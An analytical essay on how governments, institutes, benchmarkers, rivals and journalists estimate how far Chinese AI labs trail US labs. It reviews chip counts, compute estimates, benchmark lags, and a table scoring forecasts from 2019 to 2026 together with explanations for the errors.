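# How well outside observers track the progress of AI labs in other countries

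## What there is to track and who is watching

Tracking foreign AI labs means estimating how capable their current models are and how capable the next ones will be. Governments, research institutes, testing firms, the press and the labs' competitors all do this. They work mostly from public evidence: company accounts, chip sales, research papers and released models.

Most of the published work consists of Americans and Britons judging Chinese labs, partly because of which countries are ahead. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public databases of models and chips, every model at the frontier (the most capable ones publicly known at a given date) since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and labs elsewhere have tended to be further back. In spring 2025, Medium 3 from the French lab Mistral scored about 135 on Epoch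 AI's capability scale, compared with 139 for Alibaba's Qwen3, a Chinese model from the same weeks, and 147 for OpenAI's o3. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* also lists developers in Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, several of which build mainly for a home market or for business customers.

The other reason is practical. An analyst in Beijing has less to work with than one in Washington. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, reports that most Chinese labs publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. The leading American labs mostly keep their weights private. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and outsiders can only send it requests through an app or a programming interface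 (an API).

Six Chinese labs get most of the attention. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, makes the Kimi models. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud giant, makes Qwen, the most downloaded family on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University and makes GLM. MiniMax focuses on coding and on agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, makes the video generator Seedance, which has drawn more notice abroad than the company's other models. The field keeps changing, though. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models. Meituan, a food-delivery firm, joined them in June 2026 with a model trained entirely on Chinese chips.

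### From chips to release

A lab needs chips first, and analysts can add up the advanced AI chips sold legally to China because the sellers are public companies that have to report their sales. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts these purchases at over 460,000 "H100-equivalents" (the computing power of that many Nvidia H100 chips), with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000. ChinaTalk's analysts trust this part of China's total most. Smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and chips rented abroad are harder to count.

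A national total of AI chips doesn't show how many each company has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) announced a tool that covers individual American companies but treats Chinese customers as one group. Chip figures do give observers some advance notice. Epoch AI assumes that a chip goes into operation about three months after it is sold, and a lab can't train on it before then.

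Outside observers can track a lab's staff through author lists and conference programmes. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that Chinese researchers' share at top AI conferences had reached as much as half in 2022. But papers come out after the work is done, sometimes long after, and labs choose what to publish. Training data are even harder to track. Luong reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was trained on 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), but that figure doesn't show what the text was or how good it was.

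Outside observers can't see training as it happens, so they mostly reconstruct it after the model is released. The usual measure is training compute, the total number of calculations used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). This is easier to estimate for the open Chinese labs than for the American ones. Epoch AI, which gives each of its estimates a confidence rating, rates its figure of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek's R1 "Confident" and its figure of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-5 "Speculative". It has no estimate for many of Anthropic's and Google's models.

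Observers who detected every big training run would still miss some of the progress. Labs first train a base model on a huge mass of text, then improve it with more targeted training, known as post-training. In August 2026 Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and attributed all the latest gains to post-training, according to TechNode (2026). Observers therefore had no new base model training run to detect.

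A finished or nearly finished model then exists only inside the lab for a time, and outsiders see nothing of this period unless the lab talks about it. Epoch AI's database dates the publication of OpenAI's o3 to December 20, 2024, and the version customers could use to April 16, 2025, almost four months later. Outsiders can measure that gap only because OpenAI announced o3 early. If a lab says nothing beforehand, they can't tell how old a model is at release.

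Labs can launch a model before releasing its weights. Z.ai put GLM-5.3 into service on August 14 but held back the weights for two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that Z.ai wanted more time for safety work. In July, Moonshot launched Kimi K3 eleven days before it planned to release the weights.

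Outsiders can run benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing models, only at this point. Artificial Analysis, a commercial benchmarking firm, had published a score for GLM-5.3 while still listing it as a proprietary model. Governments take longer. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the standards agency NIST, finished assessing GLM-5.2 on July 8, 2026, 22 days after the model's release, and published the findings on July 17 (CAISI, 2026).

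Evaluations can come out faster, but with less testing and more uncertainty. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after Moonshot launched the model, before its weights were due to be released. They ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. Their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks and has a wider margin of error than the other models' scores.

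### Level, speed and potential

Someone who asks how good a lab is may want to know how capable its released models are (its level), how fast they are improving (its speed), or what it could build with its chips, people and money (its potential). People can easily answer one of these questions and think they have answered another.

A lab's level, speed and potential can differ, as Z.ai's did in the summer of 2026. On level, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Z.ai looked better on speed. Two months later it had GLM-5.3, which the company said scored 50% higher on an in-house coding test. A company's private test of its own product is weak evidence, but Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)* also ranked the new model eighth of 181 in its class. Z.ai looked much worse on potential because it was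 short of resources. Its 2025 revenue was $105 million, and it was on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to it.

Ample resources do not guarantee a high level of capability either. Epoch AI's compute estimate for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, seven or eight times its estimate for GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scored 147 on Epoch AI's scale and GPT-5 scored 150. Both compute figures are speculative, but the gap between them is large. Resources can also be hard to estimate. Luong cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of less than $40 billion for AI investment by China's main cloud providers in 2025, and in a footnote a Bank of America estimate of $98 billion for the country.

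Outsiders can measure a model's level by running benchmarks, but the result depends on which benchmarks they use. DeepSeek's figures for its V4 Pro model, released in April 2026, put it level with American models that were about two months old. CAISI (2026) tested the same model and found it about eight months behind. CAISI's suite included held-out benchmarks, whose tasks stay private so that developers cannot train on them. On a well-known public test of software repair, V4 Pro scored 74% against 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On CAISI's private test of translating programs from one language to another, it scored 44% against 78%. The gap may be wider on the private test partly because that test is harder and so separates models more.

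Those eight months are a backward-looking lag, the time since the frontier stood where the trailing model stands now. A forward-looking lag is the time the trailing lab will need to reach today's frontier. The two are equal only if the follower covers the same ground at the same pace as the leader did, which is sometimes doubtful. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AISI in July 2026, found that recent open-weight models matched the performance of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier on hacking tasks. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. This narrowing is evidence that the followers are covering the ground faster than the leaders did.

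UK AISI warned, however, that this did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. In CAISI's tests on a benchmark of building working attacks on software, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GLM-5.2, released two months later, scored 21%. Open-weight models could take much longer to match the April models, even if they trailed earlier ones by only a few months.

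### The observers and their access

CAISI has the clearest orders of any observer. The White House's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results, and it has done so, starting with NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that the US government has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and CAISI is now called CAISSI. Its remit, according to NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, covers the capabilities of adversaries' systems and the state of international competition.

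CAISI gets versions of American models that the public does not, with the developer's outer safety filters switched off so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. For GLM-5.2, it downloaded the publicly available weights from Hugging Face and ran them on servers it rented. The download does not include filters that run on a developer's servers, so the two arrangements are more similar than they sound. UK AISI, which has tracked hacking ability since 2023, tests it in a similar way. It thinks its setup probably slightly understates the best that open-weight models can do, because it made no special effort to tune them.

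Intelligence agencies presumably see more, including things labs mean to keep secret. They publish little of it, so their accuracy is nearly impossible to judge. In one exception, the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned in April 2026 that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was months away. As Axios reported it, the warning was about the technology in general and included no estimate for any one lab.

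Research institutes have no secret access, so they rely on collecting data over long periods. Epoch AI does this with chip sales, model sizes and test results. It also combines many benchmarks into a single capability scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Commercial benchmarkers such as Artificial Analysis aim to provide quick comparisons for people choosing a model. Artificial Analysis runs nine tests and combines the results into an index. Doing this for GLM-5.3 cost $1,238.50, so money is hardly an obstacle for others who want to check a released model's level.

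Rival labs have evidence from the logs of their own products. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Outsiders cannot check this claim against the logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. Still, rivals do not always disparage their competitors. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said that distillation could not explain how good Moonshot's Kimi K3 was.

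Journalists cover things the databases miss. Much of what Chan told Congress about Chinese chip factories, including a prototype of an advanced lithography machine in a Shenzhen lab, came from press reports. But the press is also the least careful of the observers. Axios relied on a ranking for one kind of coding when it wrote that Kimi K3 had "all but erased" the American lead. That same month, UK AISI and CAISI found the model well below the frontier at hacking. The Axios article also dates DeepSeek V4 to 2025, a year too early.

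### What the estimates are for

The most obvious use of this tracking is to evaluate export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China to keep its lead, so the size of the lead is a natural but awkward test of the policy. Chan judged that the controls had slowed Chinese labs in the near term, but also that those labs trailed closely behind. A short lag can mean that the controls are failing, or that without them there would be no lag at all, and measuring the labs' current capabilities cannot show which is true.

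Safety agreements depend on the same numbers. A government that wants its labs to pause, or to test models longer before release, has to ask how much of their lead this would use up. Epoch AI's figures for the Chinese lag since 2023 range from 4 to 14 months, and the longer lead would allow a much longer pause. For defence planners, the lag is time to prepare. UK AISI describes it as the time defenders with access to the best closed models have to repair their systems before similar hacking ability appears in models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards.

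Investors also use the estimates, and revise them abruptly. According to Gul, DeepSeek's arrival in early 2025 cut the value of American technology stocks by $1 trillion. Z.ai was worth $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and $65 billion by mid-July.

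## What observers predicted and what happened

In June 2023, six months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) argued in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* that the United States could regulate AI without fear of losing to China. Chinese researchers had told them that the country's large language models (text generators like the one behind ChatGPT) were at least two or three years behind the best American ones, and they themselves put the gap at "years, not months".

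Even the low end of the estimate was ten months too long, since the longest Chinese lag in Epoch AI's records since 2023 is 14 months. The observers also misjudged how fast China would progress. They told Americans not to worry about an imminent Chinese surge in language models, and one came within about a year and a half.

Their evidence was mostly sound, though. Baidu had launched Ernie Bot, its answer to ChatGPT, using only prerecorded examples. A Google researcher had found large plagiarised sections in a survey of the field by the Beijing Academy of AI. Among the Chinese models they reviewed, 17 used Nvidia chips and only three used Chinese-made ones. But this evidence concerned the established labs of the time. It was little help in judging DeepSeek, which its hedge-fund parent did not set up as a company until the following month, or Moonshot, which was about three months old.

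The same month, Ding gave a shorter figure in *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* (2023), an interview with the magazine Asterisk. He had found that Chinese labs took one and a half to two years to match GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. He was measuring one past case, while the estimate of two or three years was an opinion about the gap at the time, so the figures don't strictly conflict. The interviewer's suggestion that Chinese labs were perhaps a year behind turned out to be more accurate than either.

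In that interview, Ding expected Beijing to soften its strict draft rules for chatbots, and it did so in July 2023. He also said that open-source methods, which speed up the spread of a technology, weren't available to Chinese companies "right now". That claim was soon outdated, and Chinese labs are now known for their open-weight models.

### The alarms before 2023

Toner, Xiao and Ding were arguing against a common tendency to overestimate China. When the Chinese government published a national plan for AI in July 2017, many Western commentators treated its goals as achievements and called it a Sputnik moment. Two years later, *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian 2019) described it as conventional wisdom that China was close to leading the world in AI. Ding, then at Oxford, disagreed in that article because he thought people were exaggerating China's strength.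 He was right, because the models that defined the next few years, including GPT-3 and ChatGPT, were American.

Wu Dao 2.0 is the clearest case of a false alarm about a single model. The Beijing Academy of AI released it in the summer of 2021 with ten times as many parameters, or weights, as GPT-3, and Forbes called it "bigger, stronger, faster AI". Observers had inferred the model's ability from its size, but Toner, Xiao and Ding explained that more parameters don't make a better model unless data and computing power grow with them. Wu Dao 2.0 also combined the predictions of several models, which inflated the count, and its makers had posed some test questions in a way that favored it. Ding noted that by 2023 the model still had no paper and no public access, and nobody talked about it any more. Reports on Kimi K3, five years after Wu Dao 2.0, also gave the parameter count near the top,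 and that model turned out to be good.

Other warnings relied on research statistics. Around 2020, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, wrote the report "Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?". The journal China Leadership Monitor later cited it as an example of analysis that makes China look stronger than it is by relying too heavily on research and development. Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, made the same case to the Senate Intelligence Committee. He argued that patents, publications and research spending measure how well a country produces new ideas, but that its economic strength depends more on diffusion, which is how widely firms and workers adopt those ideas. By his count, about 400 American universities had at least one researcher who had published at a top AI conference,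 compared with about 100 in China.

People used the research counts to judge how advanced China's AI already was, but the counts were evidence of its potential. Those who concluded from them that China led in AI or soon would were wrong. The counts look much better now than they did in 2023 as a sign that China had enough skilled people to become a close second. How quickly a country adopts new technology is also a poor guide to its labs, because a few hundred people in Beijing or Hangzhou can train excellent models even if the country's factories and hospitals are slow to adopt software.

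### Schmidt's reversals

Schmidt has publicly changed his mind about China's progress. Around 2020 he asked whether China was winning, and he later became convinced that it was well behind. On November 18, 2024, at a Harvard event that Allison moderated, he said the United States was falling behind China, which The Harvard Crimson (2024) noted as a shift from his earlier position. In a Bloomberg interview, transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, he said a meeting had convinced him that China was "two to two and a half years behind us". He said "I'm now wrong" because in the previous couple of weeks Chinese companies had released models, including Qwen, that rivalled the best American ones, something he "never thought would be possible". By December he was saying that China had caught up over the past six months "in a way that is remarkable", according to Fox Business'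 *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt calls for 'unplugging' AI systems*.

Schmidt's retraction was honest, and he was right to lower his estimate of the American lead, but he lowered it too far. His original estimate of two years was at least ten months too long, but the United States was not falling behind in November 2024 either. OpenAI announced o3 a month after the Harvard event, and Epoch AI has never recorded a Chinese lag of less than four months.

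The pseudonymous essayist Gwern took the other side that same month and, unusually, set dates for checking the prediction. Gwern told readers to ask after 12 months whether the best AI data centre in the world was in mainland China, and after 18 months whether they were using a Chinese model for their hardest work because it was undeniably better than any Western one. The answer was no both times, in November 2025 and May 2026, as Gwern, who admitted to knowing no Mandarin, had predicted. These were easy tests, however. They could show whether China had overtaken the United States, but not whether the American lead was four months or four years.

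### The DeepSeek shock

DeepSeek released V3, a general model, on December 26, 2024, and R1, a reasoning model, on January 20, 2025. A reasoning model works through a long series of steps before it answers. OpenAI had previewed the first prominent one, o1, only four months before R1. Anyone could download both DeepSeek models and read papers on how the company had trained them.

Investors took a week to react. DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's American download chart, and on Monday, January 27, technology shares fell sharply. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. President Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", a label already given to at least one earlier event.

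Much of the alarm came from DeepSeek's report that it had spent $5.6 million on computing to train V3. That was a tiny sum by American standards, and many people read it as the price of building a frontier lab. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, told Bloomberg that the figure seemed to cover only the last round of training, Fortune (2025) reported. DeepSeek had already stated in its paper that the figure excluded the cost of earlier research and experiments.

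Hassabis also saw no "new silver bullet technologies" and said that DeepSeek was "not an outlier on the efficiency curve". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote much the same, arguing that V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older and that its cost was roughly in line with the steady fall in training costs. Both men run companies that compete with DeepSeek and had an incentive to play it down. But Amodei's range fits Epoch AI's average lag of seven months better than anything Schmidt had said in the preceding year.

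The capability of DeepSeek's model surprised observers only modestly, and most of all those who had believed in a lead of several years. DeepSeek had been publishing its methods throughout 2024. The larger mistake was made by investors, who sold Nvidia shares on the theory that labs would need fewer chips if good models were this cheap. Demand for computing power instead rose as reasoning models caught on, partly because of DeepSeek's own, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*.

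After the shock, observers settled on a gap of months rather than years. In May 2025, the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future (2025) estimated that Chinese models were three to six months behind. This was about right, though it slightly understated the gap. Qwen3, which had just been released, scored eight points below o3 on Epoch AI's scale, a gap of about seven months at the frontier's rate of progress since late 2024.

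### Before and after Kimi K3

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said that China's technology was just months behind, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026). People inside the Chinese labs sounded more pessimistic that month. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen, gave a Chinese company less than a 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. Tang Jie of Z.ai warned that the gap might be widening. Speakers at the conference where Lin and Tang appeared said American computing infrastructure was ten to a hundred times the size of China's.

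These statements don't contradict each other, because Hassabis was talking about level, Tang about speed and Lin about potential. Hassabis was right, though "months" is so vague that his claim was unlikely to be wrong. Lin's forecast can't be judged until 2029 at the earliest.

By spring, most people in Washington had an estimate of how far China trailed the United States in AI, but the estimates differed. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told a hearing that people generally put the gap at about seven months, according to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI). CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 in April put it at eight. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* put it at two or three months, shorter than any lag in Epoch AI's records and down from an earlier 12 to 14. A June 7 Politico article, reposted by Currier (2026), gave the United States "at most six to 12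 months" before China could compete with the newest American models, such as Anthropic's Mythos. The Politico figure looks like the others, but it is a forecast of how long China will take to catch up with those models, not an estimate of the current gap.

In early July, the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Moonshot, a Chinese lab with about 300 employees, released Kimi K3 on July 16.

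Gordon (2026) wrote in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Moonshot's Kimi K3 until early 2027. Moonshot claimed that K3 performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5, then the most advanced model on general sale. On Arena, a site where users compare two models' work without knowing which model produced it, developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). In Arena's broader text ranking, K3 beat the standard version of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

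Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned on the day of release that the model had been available for only hours, and that early benchmarks and viral demonstrations might exaggerate its reliability in ordinary work. But Axios soon published *China just erased America's AI lead*, which opened by declaring the lead "gone". David Sacks, a White House technology adviser and AI investor, called the Arena result "concerning" and used it to argue for lighter regulation, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, published a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI". Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* quotes him as saying that the old view of a six-to-eight-month lag no longer held and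 that the gap was now "a matter of weeks".

Others who were just as impressed estimated a longer gap. The newsletter Interconnects called K3 a true frontier model and cut its estimate of the gap from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. Dean Ball of OpenAI thought K3 matched the best public models of the first quarter of 2026 in agentic coding, which would put it 3.5 to 6.5 months behind. The Decoder collected early assessments that placed K3 level with Opus 4.8 but behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. British and American government testers found that its hacking ability was well below the frontier.

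Claims that K3 was only weeks behind came partly from counting from June, when Fable 5 replaced Opus 4.8 as Anthropic's flagship. K3 had caught up with a model that was at the frontier "just weeks ago", as Axios put it, but the lag should be measured from the day Anthropic released Opus 4.8.

Most observers before July had therefore underestimated the speed of Chinese progress by a few months, and the headlines afterwards overstated K3's level, also by a few months. SemiAnalysis's forecast, the most mocked of the summer, is harder to judge. It was about potential, and K3 did not quite reach the frontier, so the model did not disprove the literal claim, but hardly anyone who read the forecast would have expected a model this close to the frontier. Dylan Patel, the firm's founder, conceded afterwards that a very talented small team had made up for much of the shortage of chips, and added that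 Chinese companies could easily rent chips abroad. The analysts who expected a Chinese model to match Fable 5 in early 2027 may also prove right, because K3 fell short of it.

Later coverage has misstated the older estimates. A week after the launch, DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reported that China had gone from "up to five years behind" to a few months behind. Five years is much longer than even Toner, Xiao and Ding had suggested, and it makes China seem to have caught up faster than it did.

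### The forecasts of November 2026

Four months after K3, opinion had shifted again. On November 19 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences when Chinese companies use large amounts of advanced American computing power in data centres abroad, the route Patel had pointed to. OpenAI and Anthropic had also become better at blocking distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* appeared that month, and The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) predicted that the gap with American labs would widen.

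The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives the most specific information, all of it from unnamed sources. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November. One source said the release was delayed, partly because of the new safeguards against distillation, and could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power.

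Nobody can score these forecasts about speed yet, but outsiders will be able to check some of them in mid-January 2027, six months after K3. Z.ai has kept releasing models, which complicates the check. On November 23 it launched GLM-5.4, which is a quarter of the planned size of GLM-5.5, and said a new design let the model match others three or four times as big. If such claims hold up, a late flagship doesn't necessarily mean that the lab has slowed down.

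The predicted setback is also smaller than the headlines suggest. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a lag of up to nine months. CAISI had measured a lag of eight months in April, when few people thought Chinese AI was in crisis.

### Earlier technologies

Long before AI, governments both overestimated and underestimated foreign technology. On July 1, 1949, American intelligence analysts estimated that the earliest the Soviet Union could test an atomic bomb was mid-1950 and that the most probable date was mid-1953. The Soviets tested one on August 29, 1949, almost four years before the date the analysts had considered most probable. An intelligence memorandum of September 20 still repeated the old estimates, although American aircraft had already collected radioactive debris from the explosion.

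The "missile gap" was an overestimate of Soviet strength. In February 1960, American analysts predicted that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles ready to launch by mid-1961, and John F. Kennedy made the supposed Soviet lead an issue in that year's presidential campaign. After satellites began to photograph Soviet territory, analysts cut their estimate in September 1961 to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true figure was probably nearer four. They had worked out what Soviet factories could build and assumed that the factories would build it. Toner, Xiao and Ding cite this episode and the earlier "bomber gap" as warnings against overrating China.

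Japan's Fifth Generation project is the nearest parallel to the alarm over China's 2017 plan. In 1982 the Japanese trade ministry began a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason logically, using many processors at once. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a book the next year that Japan might take the lead in computing, and the Pentagon started a large AI programme. Japanese engineers built working machines, but by 1992 ordinary workstations had erased most of the machines' advantages, and the ministry was giving the software away. Foreign observers had reacted to the project's potential and treated a government's plan as a forecast.

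### Counting the errors

The table lists the estimates of Chinese AI whose outcomes are at least roughly known. "Too high" means the observer overrated China, and "too low" means the observer underrated it. Where possible, the outcomes come from Epoch AI's measured lags.

| Date | Estimate | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Conventional wisdom, in Vanian: China close to leading | American labs still ahead in 2026 | Too high (potential) |
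| 2021 | Press on Wu Dao 2.0: stronger than GPT-3 | No paper or public access two years later | Too high (level) |
| June 2023 | Toner, Xiao and Ding: two or three years behind, perhaps more | At most 14 months | Too low by 10 months or more (level, speed) |
| By 2024 | Schmidt: two to two and a half years behind | At most 14 months | Too low by 10 months or more (level) |
| Nov 2024 | Schmidt: US falling behind | US ahead by at least 4 months | Too high by 4 months or more (level) |
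| Nov 2024 | Gwern: no Chinese lead in data centres or models by the dates set | Correct | None |
| May 2025 | Recorded Future: three to six months behind | About seven months | Very small (level) |
| Jan 2026 | Hassabis: months behind | Correct | None |
| Before K3 | Asia Society: two to three months behind | At least 4 months | Too high by a month or more (level) |
| Mid-2026 | Common view: 6 to 12 months behind | K3 perhaps 3 to 5 months behind | Too low by a month or more (speed) |
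| July 2026 | Fedasiuk: a matter of weeks | K3 perhaps 3 to 5 months behind | Too high by about 2 months or more (level) |

Five of the eleven estimates were too high, three were too low and three were about right. Of the errors that can be measured in months, the two largest were the underestimates of 2023 and 2024. The overestimates of 2019 and 2021 may have been just as large, but nobody quantified them. Since 2025, no estimate in the table has been off by as much as a year, and most have been within a few months of the measured lag.

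The five-to-three split is not evidence that observers tend to overrate China. People remember and quote striking or embarrassing estimates, so a dull, correct estimate from 2022 is much harder to find. The historical cases have the same problem, since they are famous for having gone wrong. Schmidt also accounts for two of the eleven rows. The last two rows depend on a newsletter's judgement from the days after K3 came out, and if the lag was in fact longer, the "common view" would count as correct instead of wrong.

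Three of the five overestimates came within weeks of an impressive Chinese release, and two of the three underestimates came in the months before one. This pattern may partly reflect the choice of cases, because journalists ask people how far behind China is when there is a big release.

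## Why analysts in the leading centres misjudge labs elsewhere

Commentators have blamed these errors on language, false assumptions about how Chinese labs work, a fixation on chips, self-interest and the habits of spy agencies. Many of these explanations appeared after DeepSeek released R1, when commentators already knew what they had to explain. Several also explain only why observers underestimate labs, although observers have overestimated them too.

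### Unread Chinese sources

Most Western analysts can't read Chinese. The best evidence that this matters is a project that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published with the firm Amplyfi in February 2021. It used machine learning and Chinese-language web data to find Chinese companies working on AI. Two good commercial databases had not labelled most of those companies as AI-related, so an analyst who relied on the databases would have had a very incomplete list. The project doesn't show that anyone overlooked a leading lab for this reason.

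Chinese media ran glowing profiles of DeepSeek in 2023, the year it was founded, according to The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, a 2025 opinion piece. They covered its "massive" new office and its pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. But analysts could have found DeepSeek without reading Chinese, because SemiAnalysis had written about it several times in English and DeepSeek published its technical papers in English.

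Official translations have become harder to get. The US government spent decades translating foreign media through the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, later renamed the Open Source Center. By 2020 people could read its output only on government-approved computers (Cheng 2020, *China, Open-Source Information, and Transparency*), so outside researchers had no single good source on China.

Analysts who rely on English summaries also miss some detail. In the translated transcript in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Justin Lin of Alibaba gave a Chinese company a 20% chance of leading the world in three to five years, and called that "already very optimistic". The Decoder reported the figure as less than 20%, which made Lin sound slightly more pessimistic than he was.

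But reading Chinese hasn't reliably led to better estimates of the lag. Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI for a newsletter, co-wrote the 2023 article that put the gap at years. Gwern, who knows no Mandarin, did better the next year, though on easier questions. ChinaTalk's analysts, who do read Chinese, can point to one success. DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the frontier. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* said "it feels further", and CAISI measured eight months. But an analyst could have formed that impression just by using the model, without reading Chinese.

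### Mirror-imaging

Intelligence writers use the term mirror-imaging for the assumption that foreigners think and act as one's own side would. In an Asia Society essay on the US–China race, the technology executive Alvin Graylin accuses Washington of something close to it. He thinks American officials imagine a state-directed China racing towards AGI, when Chinese labs mostly compete with each other for customers and try to get cheap, good-enough AI into wide use. Z.ai earns over 60% of its revenue by installing models on business customers' own premises, and MiniMax earns about 70% from API sales abroad. He argues that even the open weights were released for commercial reasons, because Alibaba wanted cloud customers and DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers.

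This would explain some errors. Someone who thinks the Chinese state picks winners will study government plans and state-backed institutes, and so will pay too much attention to Wu Dao and too little to a hedge fund's research arm. But Graylin exaggerates the difference between the two countries' labs. DeepSeek aimed for AGI from the start, and the January 2026 conference where Lin spoke was called AGI-Next.

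Analysts can also go wrong by assuming that labs elsewhere will take a different path from their own. William Hannas, a former CIA officer who studies Chinese technology at CSET, complained to a House subcommittee in September 2023 that the fuss over language models had distracted Americans from China's "prodigious efforts" in brain-inspired AI, which he counted at some 30 labs and centres (Hannas 2023, *Managing the dual challenges of Chinese technology appropriation*). Sixteen months later, China shocked Americans with a language model built much as American labs build theirs, a development that analysts would have been better prepared for if they had simply assumed that Chinese labs would copy OpenAI.

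Mirror-imaging surely happens, but only a handful of cases suggest that it distorts estimates of capability, and at least one case suggests the opposite.

### Attention to famous firms

Analysts mostly study companies they already know. In 2023 they therefore treated Baidu's troubles as evidence about Chinese AI in general, and many people who had noticed DeepSeek dismissed it as a side project of High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owned it.

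The Cipher Brief suggests that analysts could have started with places instead of companies. Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home city, runs China's largest scheme of "computing vouchers", which reimburses up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year of model developers' spending on computing. The Cipher Brief argues that anyone following such policies would have watched Hangzhou's start-ups. That is easier to believe in hindsight, because the same approach would have led analysts to every other AI company in the city, most of which never surprised outside observers.

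Still, this explanation is better supported than most. The CSET search showed that standard databases leave out most of the field. The same thing happened again after R1 made DeepSeek famous. Observers waited for DeepSeek's next model, which disappointed them when it arrived in April 2026. The surprises that summer came from Z.ai and Moonshot.

### Chip limits as a ceiling

Export controls limit the computing power Chinese labs can get, so many analysts concluded that Chinese models could not come close to the frontier. SemiAnalysis was still arguing this way two weeks before Kimi K3 came out.

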